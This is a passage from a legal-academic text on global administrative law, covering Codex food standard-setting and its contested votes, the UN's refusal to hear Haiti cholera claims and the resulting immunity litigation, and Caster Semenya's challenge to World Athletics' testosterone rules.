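The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes general rules about food and does most of its work in the open, whereas the Security Council's sanctions committee makes decisions about named people in private. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) created Codex in 1963 to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. Its members, 188 states and the EU, adopt limits on pesticide residues, rules for labels, and specifications for individual products such as canned crab. Anyone can find out what Codex is working on and can comment through a government or an accredited organisation. But taking part requires money and staff time, and the countries and companies that can spare them attend far more often.

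### From proposal to standard

A standard normally passes through eight steps. A government or a Codex committee proposes it, with a paper on its aims and urgency. The Commission, which meets once a year, decides whether to take up the work (step 1). Its Secretariat arranges a draft (step 2) and sends it to all members and observer organisations for comment (step 3). A specialist committee discusses the comments and amends the draft (step 4), and the Commission considers the amended draft (step 5). A second round of comments (step 6) and another committee discussion (step 7) follow before the Commission adopts the text (step 8). The process can take several years, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts*, although the Commission can skip steps 6 and 7 when a draft meets little opposition. Member governments host the committees. The Turkish Ministry of Agriculture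 and Forestry lists Canada as host for labelling, China for food additives and the United States for food hygiene.

Codex therefore meets many of the standards of global administrative law. It publishes drafts, comments and meeting reports, and the reports list everyone who attended. More than 200 observer organisations, including trade associations, consumer groups and other UN agencies, may speak and circulate papers, though only members can vote. Scientific advice comes from separate panels. For additives and veterinary drugs, FAO and WHO convene the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, whose scientists assess the evidence and recommend limits. The Commission then decides whether to adopt them, so outsiders can compare the decision with the advice.

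Codex is weaker on giving reasons and providing review. A committee receives the comments but does not have to answer them in writing, and no outside body can annul a standard because the Commission followed a flawed procedure in adopting it.

### How voluntary standards gained legal effect

For the first thirty years of Codex, governments could ignore its standards without much legal risk. Since 1995, the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, has required members to base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist, and it names Codex as the body that sets them. WTO tribunals presume that a national rule is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. A country may adopt a stricter rule, but it needs a scientific justification, and an exporting country can challenge the rule.

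Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate*, argues that Codex standards deprive national regulators of their discretion even though they are not binding. Small countries lose more discretion than large ones because risk assessments and trade litigation are expensive.

WTO tribunals can give a standard this effect even if Codex members did not all agree to it. In a 2002 dispute between Peru and the European Community over which fish could be sold as sardines, the Appellate Body held that a standard adopted without consensus could still count as international. The case arose under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers most labelling. Alemanno and Capodieci (2012), in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, saw good reasons to extend the ruling to food safety. If it were extended, a food safety standard passed by a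 margin of two votes would have the same legal weight as one passed unanimously.

Much of the pressure on governments comes without any lawsuit. Russ, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You*, found that exporting countries intervened 245 times in WTO bodies over commercial milk formula between 1995 and 2019, never as part of a formal dispute. They raised their complaints in committees and in negotiations with countries that wanted to join the WTO, and many of the complaints cited departures from Codex standards. Thailand, for example, proposed restrictions to stop companies from using toddler formula to promote infant formula, but passed a weaker law after repeated complaints. The complaints may not have been the only cause, since companies could also lobby the Thai government directly.

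### Who attends

*Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives the best recent count of participants, drawn from the labelling committee's reports on five meetings between 2016 and 2023, when it was working on guidelines for nutrition labels on the front of food packages. An average of 61 countries attended, of which about 29 were high-income, 18 upper-middle-income, ten lower-middle-income and three low-income. Low-income countries made up 14 per cent of the world's countries in 2016 but only 5 per cent of these delegations. Poorer countries often copy Codex texts into their own law word for word, whether or not they helped to write them.

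Companies attend both through trade associations with observer status and as members of government delegations. The national delegates at an average meeting included 34 industry representatives, 29 health ministry officials and two people from civil society groups. Coca-Cola representatives sat in the delegations of sixteen countries over the period. Industry made up an average of 63 per cent of the observers, and civil society 9 per cent. The study's abstract gives industry's share as 84 per cent, without explaining the difference.

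Participation can be unequal even when the rules are the same for everyone. The New Zealand Ministry for Primary Industries allows both consumer and industry organisations to send advisers with its Codex delegation. These advisers cannot vote, may speak at the meeting only if the head of the delegation asks them to, and must pay their own expenses. A dairy exporter can cover those expenses much more easily than a breastfeeding charity can.

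Attendance over many years is even more uneven. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022) covers eleven sessions of the nutrition committee from 2009 to 2019, when the committee took up the revision of its standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for older infants and young children. Of the 189 Codex members, 134 came at least once, but only 37 came to nine or more sessions and 49 came to just one or two. Thirty of the 37 regular members brought private-sector delegates at some point, and such delegates made up a majority of Germany's delegation every year. The study's national averages for the private-sector share of delegations can mislead because they leave out years in which a country brought nobody from industry; Sudan's average of 100 per cent, for example, is based on a single session.

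Neither study measures influence. Public health researchers carried out both, and they chose committees where food companies have a lot at stake. A committee on laboratory methods might look different. Boatwright and colleagues also class food and drug standards agencies as non-health bodies, which probably understates the presence of officials concerned with health. Industry did not get everything it wanted on follow-up formula. Russ and colleagues report that, as of 2021, the committee had dropped the term "cross-promotion" from its draft, as exporters preferred, but health advocates had won a footnote saying that some countries regulate these products as breast-milk substitutes. The United States had opposed the footnote, which could protect those countries in a trade dispute.

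Even a government that can afford to attend needs to know what a meeting will discuss. In 2016 the proposal for front-of-pack labels came up under the agenda item "Other Business and Future Work". The International Association of Consumer Food Organizations complained that many governments' nutrition specialists had stayed away because nothing on the agenda appeared to concern nutrition. Codex had published the agenda, but the specialists who most needed to know about the proposal could easily have missed it.

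### Growth hormones, 1995

Codex usually adopts standards by consensus, which in practice means nobody present objects strongly enough to stop them. When consensus fails, each member present has one vote and a simple majority is enough. The two best-known votes concerned drugs that make livestock grow faster or leaner.

| Year | Motion | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Postpone the decision on five growth hormones | 28 | 31 | 5 |
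| 1995 | Adopt the hormone limits | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1995 | Postpone the decision on bovine somatotropin | 33 | 31 | 6 |
| 2011 | Proceed to a vote on ractopamine | 59 | 68 | 9 |
| 2012 | Vote on ractopamine in secret | 92 | 41 | Not given |
| 2012 | Proceed to a vote on ractopamine | 68 | 64 | Not given |
| 2012 | Adopt the ractopamine limits | 69 | 67 | 7 |

By 1995 the limits for five growth hormones had reached step 8. Their supporters wanted a decision based on the scientific evidence then available. The European Community had banned such hormones since 1988, including in imported meat, and its members wanted to wait for a scientific conference it was organising for later that year. Part of the argument was over whether Codex should consider anything besides health. At the same session, Codex adopted principles that put science first but allowed for other factors, despite opposition from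 the Community's members.

Spain, speaking for those members, asked for a roll-call vote on postponement and lost it. The United States then requested a secret ballot on the limits themselves, a majority agreed, and the limits passed. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session therefore shows how each country voted on postponement but not on adoption. The European Commission's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted the decision to make Codex more transparent, and warned that the Community might rethink its participation. Several of its member states immediately distanced themselves from the threat. Consumers International, an observer, also thought the session had not improved transparency or consumers' confidence.

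Poorer countries did not vote as a bloc. Algeria, India and Kenya supported postponement, while Botswana, Ghana and Tanzania opposed it. On bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises milk yields, some countries changed sides and the Europeans won the postponement they wanted. The United Kingdom, which had supported postponement on the growth hormones, voted against it here, while Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea switched from opposing postponement to supporting it.

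European governments lost the vote on growth hormones, but the European Community kept its ban. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits did not bind members (Hansard, 1995). The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO the following year. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against it because the Community had no adequate risk assessment. But it held that a country can base a rule on a Codex standard without conforming to it in every respect, which left governments somewhat more freedom than exporters had hoped. The Community kept the ban, and in 1999 the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs, a cost that a poorer exporter might not have been able to bear.

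### Ractopamine, 2012

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The joint expert committee assessed it in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and recommended residue limits. These had been held at step 8 since 2010. American officials argued that the science was settled, apart from a pending limit for lung tissue, and that politics should not block a safe standard. The Council of the European Union (2012) recorded that the opponents included the EU, China, India and Russia. The EU cited a 2009 opinion from its food safety agency that found the evidence of safety insufficient, and also objected on animal welfare grounds.

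After failing to get a vote in 2011, the supporters tried again in Rome in July 2012. Ghana asked for the vote, and this time the EU asked for a secret ballot, which its observer had condemned in 1995. The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, so the result would have been a tie if one supporter had voted the other way. The USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) gives the three counts from that session shown above. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) confirms the last count and adds the seven abstentions.

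According to the American report, 144 member countries attended. Codex had 185 members, so around forty were absent from a vote that two of them could have reversed. Better attendance might not have helped the EU, because the absent countries might have split as poorer countries did in 1995.

The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations, and the EU kept its ban. The draft conclusions in the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) called for a separate, ractopamine-free production chain for meat sent to Europe from countries that allowed the drug. They also suggested that Codex stop work early on drafts with no prospect of consensus, or suspend them at step 8. Some governments wanted any vote to require a large majority. The United States, which had won, also said that votes should be rare. Unlike the EU, Taiwan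 gave notice of permitted ractopamine levels in imported beef six weeks after the vote, though the Codex decision may not have been the main reason.

A standard can wait for years when members prefer consensus to another narrow vote, as happened with bovine somatotropin. Its limits had been at step 8 since 1995. The Commission asked for a new scientific review in 2012, debated the limits at length in 2015, and again left them at step 8, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). Requiring broader agreement protects the losing side in a vote like the one on ractopamine, but it also lets a large minority block a standard that the scientists support.

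### What an equal right to comment is worth

Codex gives its poorest member the same vote and the same chance to comment as the United States. This equality has some value, because a small country that attends a close vote can decide it, and a health ministry with no travel budget can still send written comments. But most standards never come to a vote. Committees and working groups settle the wording over several years, so a country that attends one session in five has little chance to defend its suggestions, and it cannot object if it is absent when the Commission seeks consensus.

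Unequal participation matters more for some standards than for others, and Kingsbury's distinction between coordination and cooperation problems helps explain why. When the problem is coordination, as with canned crab, a country that missed the meetings may be content with whatever specification the others chose, because it mainly needs a common one. Formula labels and veterinary drugs raise cooperation problems, since members have opposed interests and those who stay away are likely to bear burdens that others have chosen for them. The complaint that consultation favours those who can pay for it is strongest in such cases. The Indian international lawyer B. S. Chimni makes a broader version of this complaint against global administrative law.

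### Attempts to make participation more equal

Codex members discussed a trust fund for developing countries in 1995, but it began work only in March 2004, after raising US$500,000. By the end of 2015 it had supported over 2,300 participants from developing and transition economies and trained more than 1,200 people, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. A second fund, launched in January 2016, focuses on strengthening national Codex offices. It has run 43 projects involving 62 countries, and the Commission's *Codex Trust Fund* reports better national capacity and more awareness among policymakers. However, the Commission's guidance for delegates states that the fund does not currently support attending meetings in person.

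These figures show what the funds paid for, but not whether any standard changed as a result. Stronger national offices should help a country decide what it wants, and that benefit may last longer than the benefit of a funded trip. But an average of only three low-income countries still attended the labelling committee's meetings after 2015, so training at home has not been enough to get the poorest members to attend.

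During the pandemic, the labelling committee held its 2021 meeting online, so participants did not have to pay for travel. Boatwright and colleagues found that participation rose by about half in most categories. The exception was civil society groups, for which a shortage of staff who can follow years of technical drafting may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of travel.

Governments could change the make-up of their own delegations without waiting for Codex. Russ and colleagues recommend that health ministries take the lead, that governments reconsider including industry representatives, and that Codex screen participants for conflicts of interest. They accept that companies have data and expertise the committees need, but want a clearer line between supplying information and steering decisions. Belgium and South Africa attended all eleven sessions in Silva and colleagues' study without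 any private-sector delegates, so regular participation does not depend on industry's help. The attendance figures do not show whether the absence of industry delegates made these countries' positions better for public health.

Codex was revising its rulebook in 2025, but the changes did not go nearly so far. Its committee on general principles sent amendments to four sections to the Commission for adoption and noted a set of editorial updates (Leprêtre, 2025). New Zealand and the United States supported a discussion paper on whether step 2 of the procedure should still refer to the International Dairy Federation. The federation, a trade association, attended all five of the labelling meetings that Boatwright and colleagues counted. By mid-2025 at least forty countries had adopted front-of-pack nutrition labels, and Shats, Berasi and colleagues (2025), in *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius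 guidelines on nutrition labelling*, describe legal and trade threats against governments that introduced them.

Codex could also give extra weight to comments from countries that would have to apply a standard but could not attend the drafting. Members would then have to agree on whose comments counted for more, and those who benefit from the present arrangement have little reason to do so. A duty to answer comments would be easier to adopt. Consumer groups have complained that the labelling committee's reports omit points made in papers circulated at its meetings, so later meetings may never return to them. If the committee had to reply in writing to each substantial objection, a ministry that could not afford to send a delegation could send a letter and at least learn why its objection was rejected. Companies would also receive replies, and they would probably send more letters.

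## Cholera in Haiti: a United Nations wrong with no court to hear it

UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in October 2010, and more than 9,000 people died of it. Victims asked the UN for a hearing, compensation and a public apology, and received the apology in 2016. No court or tribunal has decided whether the UN owes them anything, because it is immune from suit in national courts and would not provide the alternative that its own treaties require. The spill that started the epidemic was an accident in the running of a camp, whereas global administrative law usually deals with rules and listings. But the UN's refusal to consider some 5,000 claims was an administrative decision about particular people, and nobody outside the organisation could review it.

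### The outbreak

Haiti had no recorded cholera before 2010. *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2016) gives the fullest official account of how it arrived. Alston was then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, an independent expert who reports to UN bodies but is not on their staff. Nepalese troops began arriving at a camp near Mirebalais on 8 October 2010, after finishing training in Kathmandu during a cholera outbreak there. On 16 or 17 October, a contractor emptied the camp's waste tanks. The pit meant for the waste was full, so the driver dumped the load, and much of it ran into a stream that feeds the Artibonite River. Many people downstream depended on the river for water, and cholera spread among them almost at once.

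By 28 May 2016 the UN had counted 9,145 deaths and 779,212 infections, at least 7 per cent of the population. Researchers thought the true number of deaths was considerably higher. When the epidemic died out in early 2019, the official count was over 9,700 deaths and about 820,000 cases.

Some scientists at first suspected that cholera bacteria already living in Haitian waters had multiplied after the earthquake of January 2010. A panel of experts appointed by the Secretary-General rejected this in May 2011. It found that human waste had contaminated the stream with a South Asian strain, but it also blamed Haiti's poor sanitation and health care. Poor sanitation helps explain why so many Haitians fell ill, but not how the disease reached the country. The panel concluded that the outbreak was "not the fault of" any group or individual, and UN officials relied on that phrase for years. In 2013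 the same experts wrote that people at the camp were the most likely source, and explained that by "no fault" they had meant nobody spread the disease deliberately. Alston pointed out that the legal question was negligence, which the panel had not examined.

### Immunity and the promised alternative

The UN's immunity comes from the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. Section 2 protects the organisation from "every form of legal process" unless it has expressly waived its immunity in the particular case. Section 29 in turn requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes over contracts and other disputes "of a private law character", which roughly means claims that one private person could bring against another, such as for an injury. A person run over by a UN driver therefore cannot sue in a local court, but should have somewhere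 else to take the claim.

The UN's model agreement with countries that host peacekeepers provides for a standing claims commission. The UN appoints one member, the host government appoints another, and the two sides choose the chair together. If they cannot agree, either may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to choose. The commission's awards are binding. The UN's 2004 agreement with Haiti also provided for one.

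No claims commission existed in Haiti or anywhere else. The United Nations (1997) told its member states that it had never set one up in half a century of peacekeeping. It suggested that host governments might have lacked interest, or that claimants might have been satisfied with the existing local claims review boards. Those boards consist of UN officials, and the UN conceded in the same report that it might appear to be "a judge in its own case". It therefore wanted to keep the commission available to claimants, but no mission has established one since.

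In 1998, the General Assembly limited what claimants could recover from the UN. Compensation for injury, illness or death follows local standards and cannot exceed $50,000, and the UN pays nothing for pain and suffering. The Secretary-General had argued that host countries benefit from peacekeeping and should bear some of its risks, and that paying claims leaves less public money for other missions. He accepted that no ceiling should apply to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. He also proposed a six-month deadline so that claimants would file before witnesses dispersed. The cap and the deadline are severe, but they make sense only if the UN expects to pay valid claims.

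### "Not receivable"

On 3 November 2011 lawyers for about 5,000 victims filed a petition with the UN mission. They asked for a fair hearing, compensation, measures to prevent further infection, and a public acknowledgement of responsibility with an apology. Nearly sixteen months later, in February 2013, the UN's chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, expressed sympathy but wrote that the claims were "not receivable" under Section 29, because considering them would require "a review of political and policy matters". By her reasoning, they were not private disputes, and the UN had no duty to settle them. The lawyers asked for a mediator or at least a meeting. O'Brien refused both in July, saying that the claims were not receivable.

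Under the four duties, the UN had given the petitioners a reason, but only in its weakest form. The letter did not explain which policies a hearing would have to review, and the UN has never published the legal opinion behind it. The UN had also classified the claims itself, when only one of the two possible classifications obliged it to provide a hearing.

Alston found the classification unconvincing. The victims alleged that the UN had failed to screen its troops, manage its waste, test the water and act promptly once people were ill. A landowner or company could face the same accusations, and the UN regularly pays for negligence in traffic accidents. In earlier practice, "political" claims had meant complaints about decisions of the Security Council or General Assembly. The UN had turned away claims that its forces failed to stop the killing in Rwanda and at Srebrenica, but those claims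 concerned how peacekeepers carried out their central task. The nearest precedent was a set of claims over lead poisoning at UN camps in Kosovo, which the UN also refused to receive. A former UN official who had handled such cases for ten years could recall no other refusal on this ground.

The UN's position is stronger on one point than Alston allows. Whether to test every soldier from a country with cholera is a general policy question that affects how quickly the UN can deploy troops and which countries will send them. Emptying a waste tank safely is not a policy question of that kind. A claims commission could have separated the two issues. If any accident that exposes a faulty policy counts as political, very few serious claims against the UN will ever count as private.

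### The New York case

In October 2013, the victims sued the UN, its Haiti mission, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and Edmond Mulet, a former head of the mission, in federal court in New York. The UN did not appear. The American government intervened to argue that all four were immune, and the judge dismissed the case in January 2015. The appeal court, the Second Circuit, upheld the dismissal on 18 August 2016 in *Georges v. United Nations*, which deals with three arguments.

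The victims mainly argued that Sections 2 and 29 of the 1946 Convention form a bargain, so that the UN has immunity only if it offers another remedy. The judges held that the text does not make one section depend on the other. No conditional words such as "if" or "provided that" connect them, and Section 2 names a single exception, express waiver, which implies that there are no others. The court also gave weight to the American government's reading of the treaty, which matched its own. In 1998 the UN had told the International Court of Justice that its immunity "does not leave a plaintiff without remedy", because Section 29 provides one. The judges thought this showed at most that the duty to provide a remedy was binding.

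The victims next argued that the UN had broken an essential term of the Convention and so lost its benefits. The court held that individuals have no standing to complain of a breach of a treaty between states unless a state protests or the treaty gives them that right. No state had protested, and the court did not decide whether the UN had broken the term. Finally, the American plaintiffs claimed a constitutional right of access to the courts. The judges answered that this reasoning would also abolish the immunity of judges, prosecutors and legislators.

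The judgment is a persuasive reading of Section 2, but it left no one able to enforce the UN's duty. The victims could not rely on the breach because they were not states, and Haiti, the state most directly concerned, did not complain. The Convention has a procedure for disagreements between the UN and a member, in which the International Court of Justice gives an opinion that both must accept as decisive, but Haiti has not used it. Its government depended heavily on UN aid and on the mission itself, which probably made it reluctant to confront the UN.

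The court upheld the UN's immunity, which Alston had accepted. It did not rule on the UN's refusal to provide a remedy under Section 29, which was what he had called "legally indefensible". Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016), a lawyer's commentary, nonetheless argued that the ruling proved Alston wrong, although the writer thought that the UN ought now to offer some process.

A second group of victims sued in the Eastern District of New York, in *LaVenture et al v. United Nations et al*. They argued that *Georges* was a narrow ruling, and that the UN had expressly waived its immunity when it accepted liability in the 1990s for damage caused by peacekeeping operations. They lost in 2017 and again on appeal in 2018, because the courts found that accepting liability did not amount to agreeing to be sued.

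### Why the UN wants immunity

The UN works in countries whose governments and courts may be hostile to it, and some would use lawsuits to obstruct its work or extract money. If courts in nearly 200 states could each judge a peacekeeping mission, their rulings would conflict, and the mission might have to take instructions from judges in the host country. Most critics of the UN's conduct in Haiti, including Alston, accept this case for immunity.

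Officials and diplomats also refused compensation because they feared that it would bring a flood of other claims, that countries might stop contributing troops, and that it would cost too much. The plaintiffs in New York wanted $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness, or almost $40 billion on the official figures, nearly five times the UN's annual peacekeeping budget. These are arguments for limiting payments, and the UN already had a limit. Compensation at local standards would have cost much less, and many petitioners might have had to ask the Secretary-General to extend the deadline for claims, as he can in exceptional circumstances.

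The UN had also paid for damage by peacekeepers without giving up its immunity. In 1965 it agreed to pay Belgium a lump sum for harm that UN agents had done in violation of international law, and it made similar agreements with Luxembourg and Italy. In each case a European government negotiated with the UN, while the Haitian victims were represented only by their own lawyers.

### Hovell's argument about due process

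In *Due process in the United Nations*, the international lawyer Devika Hovell (2016) compares the UN's response in Haiti with the Security Council's sanctions on individuals and finds that in both cases the UN weakened its own authority by resisting procedural limits. She proposes to begin with the values that a fair procedure serves. Most critics argued instead that some rule of international law obliged the UN to give the victims a hearing. Hovell criticises this usual legal approach as formalistic because it searches treaties and custom for a binding rule.

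She identifies three values of fair procedure. On the instrumental view, a procedure is good if it leads to better decisions. On the dignitarian view, people deserve a hearing because a decision affects them, even if the hearing does not change the result. On the public interest view, procedure also matters to people outside the case, who need to see officials exercising power properly. Each value supports a different step in Haiti. An inquiry with lawyers on both sides would soon have exposed the weakness of the "no fault" finding. Meeting the petitioners would have shown them some respect, even if they received no money. Publishing the findings would have helped other countries judge whether it was safe to host a UN mission.

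This approach lets victims be heard without first proving a disputed legal rule, and it allows remedies outside the courts. Its weakness is that an organisation can agree with all three values and still do nothing. Rosa Freedman, in *UN-Accountable?*, shares Hovell's conclusions but considers the Haitian case more complex than Hovell does. The comparison with sanctions also poses a problem for any argument against relying on courts, since lawsuits such as *Kadi* did prompt the Council to act. But the Council needed Europe's cooperation, whereas the UN could keep refusing the Haitian claims without any court's help.

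### An apology and a trust fund

For most of this period UN officials said as little as possible. Alston later wrote in *Extracting Accountability* that the UN's Office of Legal Affairs had told them not to discuss responsibility in public. Alvarez (2014), in *The United Nations in the Time of Cholera*, called the case a public relations disaster as well as a public health one. In June 2016, 158 members of the US Congress urged their government to press the UN for compensation.

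That August someone leaked a draft of Alston's report to the *New York Times*. The UN then acknowledged playing a part in the outbreak and promised a "new approach", with material help for victims. Ban's deputy said that "you can combine a firm legal position with compassion", as *UN Pledges Assistance to Haiti Cholera Victims, Avoids Legal Responsibility* (2016) records. On 1 December Ban apologised in the General Assembly, partly in Haitian Creole. He said that the UN had not done enough about the outbreak and was "profoundly sorry" for its role, but he did not accept legal responsibility.

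Publicity therefore led to an acknowledgement that five years of petitions and lawsuits had not produced, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the litigation. The lawsuit had kept the story in the newspapers, and the UN changed its position in the same week it won the appeal. Some officials had said they favoured a remedy but could do nothing while the case was pending. If they meant it, the victims' defeat in court removed an obstacle to a remedy.

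The UN's fundraising failed. The Himalayan Times reported in October 2016 that the UN wanted to raise at least $400 million, half for treating cholera and improving water and sanitation, and half for those who had suffered most. All of it depended on voluntary contributions from governments, which had so far pledged only 18 per cent of the $2.2 billion required by an earlier plan to eliminate cholera. In 2020 a group of UN human rights experts said that the new fund had raised about 5 per cent of its target and spent $3.2 million. The money spent, roughly four dollars for each recorded case, went to community projects, not to individuals. In Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Violations of the Right to Effective Remedy*, the victims' representatives had already called the new approach fundamentally inadequate.

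The experts blamed many of the shortcomings on the UN's choice to accept a moral responsibility but not a legal one. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic complaint prompts UN experts to urge justice for Haiti cholera epidemic* quotes their remark that asking states for a charitable contribution "is entirely different from payments linked to a legal obligation". A binding award from a claims commission would have been an expense of the organisation, which the Charter requires member states to share, whereas contributions to a trust fund are voluntary. The experts had also heard that victims had too little say in designing the projects, although the UN had promised in 2016 to consult them.

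Publicity also failed to produce a reliable finding about what had gone wrong in the camp and who should have prevented it. In 2015, more than four years after the spill, the UN's internal auditors reported that the mission's waste management was still unsatisfactory. The UN had also effectively rejected some of its own panel's main suggestions for screening peacekeepers and treating them preventively. A tribunal could have required the UN to explain both problems, though it might not have fixed either.

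### Jam v. IFC

American law has since become less protective of some other international organisations. In 2015 Indian fishermen and farmers sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. The IFC had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, which they said had damaged their water, air and fishing grounds. The IFC's internal watchdog had found that the IFC supervised the project poorly, but could not order it to do anything.

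The IFC relied on a 1945 American statute that gives international organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. In 1945 that immunity was almost complete. Since then Congress has allowed people to sue foreign governments in some circumstances, in particular over commercial activities connected with the United States. In February 2019 the Supreme Court decided by seven votes to one, in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, that the statute gives organisations the immunity governments have now, not the immunity they had in 1945. An organisation that relies only on the statute can therefore be sued over its commercial activities.

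The ruling does not reach the UN, whose immunity rests on the 1946 Convention as well as on the statute. The Supreme Court cited the Convention as an example of how founding states can give an organisation broader protection, and the founders of an AI regulator could do the same. Even without the Convention, the Haitian victims would probably have failed. US courts hear negligence claims against a foreign government only when the injury happens in the United States, and running a peacekeeping camp is hardly a commercial activity. The Indian plaintiffs did not get a trial either. In 2021 an appeal court dismissed their case because the conduct at its centre had taken place in India, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it again the following year.

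## Caster Semenya and World Athletics: review of a private world regulator

Unlike the UN, World Athletics, the governing body of track and field, has no immunity from suit. But athletes who want to compete at the top level must agree to take challenges to its rules to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne. The South African runner Caster Semenya spent seven years contesting World Athletics' limits on natural testosterone in some women's events. She lost before the arbitrators and then before Switzerland's highest court. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that the Swiss judges had not examined her case closely enough, but it declined to decide whether the limits violated her rights.

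### A private association that controls a profession

World Athletics, formerly the International Association of Athletics Federations, is a private association under Monaco law. It has authority over runners in South Africa or India because it regulates the international competitions on which an elite career depends, not because any treaty or statute gave it that authority. An athlete it excludes has nowhere comparable to compete. National federations apply its rules at home. Governments have limited influence over these federations because, as Kingsbury explains, international sports bodies forbid government interference and can shut a country's athletes out of competition.

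The same power makes arbitration compulsory. An elite athlete who refuses an arbitration clause gives up the profession, whereas a company negotiating with another can refuse one and look for a different partner. The 2018 testosterone rules gave CAS exclusive jurisdiction and were meant to rule out any appeal from its decisions. According to *Semenya vs Switzerland*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, the European judges likened the federations' powers to a power to make regulations.

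In Semenya's case CAS applied the federation's own constitution and rules, with the law of Monaco as a fallback. Because CAS has its seat in Lausanne, an athlete who loses there can appeal on narrow grounds to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The 2018 rules banned such appeals, but the court disregarded the ban because an athlete can waive the right to appeal only by an express declaration. An athlete who thinks the Swiss court treated them unfairly can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. That court is separate from the EU's courts and hears cases against states, not sports federations.

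### Dutee Chand and the missing evidence

Under athletics rules that took effect in 2011, a woman whose blood testosterone reached 10 nanomoles per litre (nmol/L) could compete in women's events only if she lowered it or showed that she gained no advantage from it because her body was resistant to the hormone. The usual range is 0.06 to 1.68 nmol/L for women and 7.7 to 29.4 nmol/L for men.

In 2014 Indian sports authorities applied these rules to exclude the sprinter Dutee Chand, and she appealed to CAS. Kingsbury reports that the federation defended its rules without much vigour, since it knew that the science and public attitudes were changing, and that the Indian authorities had by then changed their position and supported her. The arbitrators found that the rules discriminated between two groups of women, so the federation had to justify them. In July 2015 they held that it had not produced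 enough evidence of how much high natural testosterone improved a woman's performance. They suspended the rules for up to two years and said the rules would become void unless the federation produced better evidence.

Chand could have gone to the Indian courts instead, at least against the Sports Authority of India, a government agency over which CAS had no jurisdiction. Kingsbury thinks she would have had a strong case in administrative law. However, an Indian judgment would have bound only those within the Indian courts' jurisdiction, while the CAS award suspended the rules for women everywhere. The suspension led Semenya to stop her own hormone treatment.

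### The 2018 rules and the Semenya award

In April 2018 the federation issued new rules for races from 400 metres to one mile, a range that excluded the distances Chand ran. The rules applied to women with certain differences of sex development (DSD), and an amendment during the litigation limited them to those with XY chromosomes. These athletes had to bring their testosterone below 5 nmol/L for six months before competing internationally in those races, and then keep it there.

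Semenya had won the Olympic 800 metres in 2012 and 2016. She had taken contraceptives to lower her testosterone under the earlier rules, reported serious side effects, and refused to take them again. In June 2018 she and Athletics South Africa, the national federation, challenged the new rules at CAS. The arbitrators heard the case over five days and had 32 expert statements in the file. In April 2019 a majority of them ruled against her.

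The arbitrators' reasoning, which the European Court of Human Rights (2025) reproduces at length, followed the same structure as in *Chand*. They found that the rules discriminated on grounds of legal sex and innate biological characteristics, so the federation had to show that the rules were a necessary, reasonable and proportionate way to ensure fair competition among women. Semenya did not dispute that aim.

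Whether the rules were necessary depended on the size of the advantage. The majority accepted that testosterone was the main cause of the gap between men's and women's performances. They also relied on how often women with 5-ARD, a rare condition, had succeeded in these events. They did not put a figure on the advantage but thought it large enough to undermine fair competition. They found the rules reasonable for much the same reasons.

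The arbitrators struggled most with proportionality. They weighed fair competition against the side effects of contraceptives, the intimate medical examinations, and the likelihood that an athlete's absence from a race would reveal her condition. The most serious problem was whether athletes could comply at all. While Semenya was taking her medication as prescribed, her testosterone had varied between 0.5 and 7.85 nmol/L, always within the old limit but sometimes above the new one. Because test results took days, a runner could not know on race day whether she was eligible.

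The arbitrators had "grave concerns" about how the rules would work in practice, but the majority upheld them because the federation had not yet applied them and the difficulties of compliance were unproven. The arbitrators also thought the evidence for the 1,500 metres and the mile was thin, and suggested that the federation consider postponing the rules for those events. They had asked both sides to let them decide the case on general grounds of fairness, which might have allowed a compromise. The federation at first declined and later offered limited consent, which Semenya and Athletics South Africa rejected.

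In *Chand*, the lack of evidence about performance counted against the federation, but in *Semenya* the lack of evidence about compliance counted against the athlete, even though the federation still had to justify its rules. The majority's reason was that nobody had yet tried to comply with the 5 nmol/L limit. But this meant that if the limit proved unworkable, athletes would have to bear the consequences before they could prove it.

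Kingsbury calls the two cases "classic administrative law", because one body made a rule and another examined the evidence and justification for it. Of the four duties, CAS did best on reasons and review. Participation was also fairly good at this stage. Both athletes took part in person, though Chand faced a language barrier, and other elite women found ways to make their views known.

The federation had done much less when it wrote the rules. Kingsbury found little publicity about its consultations and no sign of a notice-and-comment process. He was puzzled that CAS paid so little attention to this. WTO bodies have at least described how international standard-setters should proceed. CAS told the federation what evidence it needed, but not whom it had to consult before making another rule.

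### A narrow appeal in Switzerland

Semenya appealed to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court in May 2019. Its presiding judge suspended the rules for her within days, then lifted the suspension in July. The court dismissed her appeal in August 2020.

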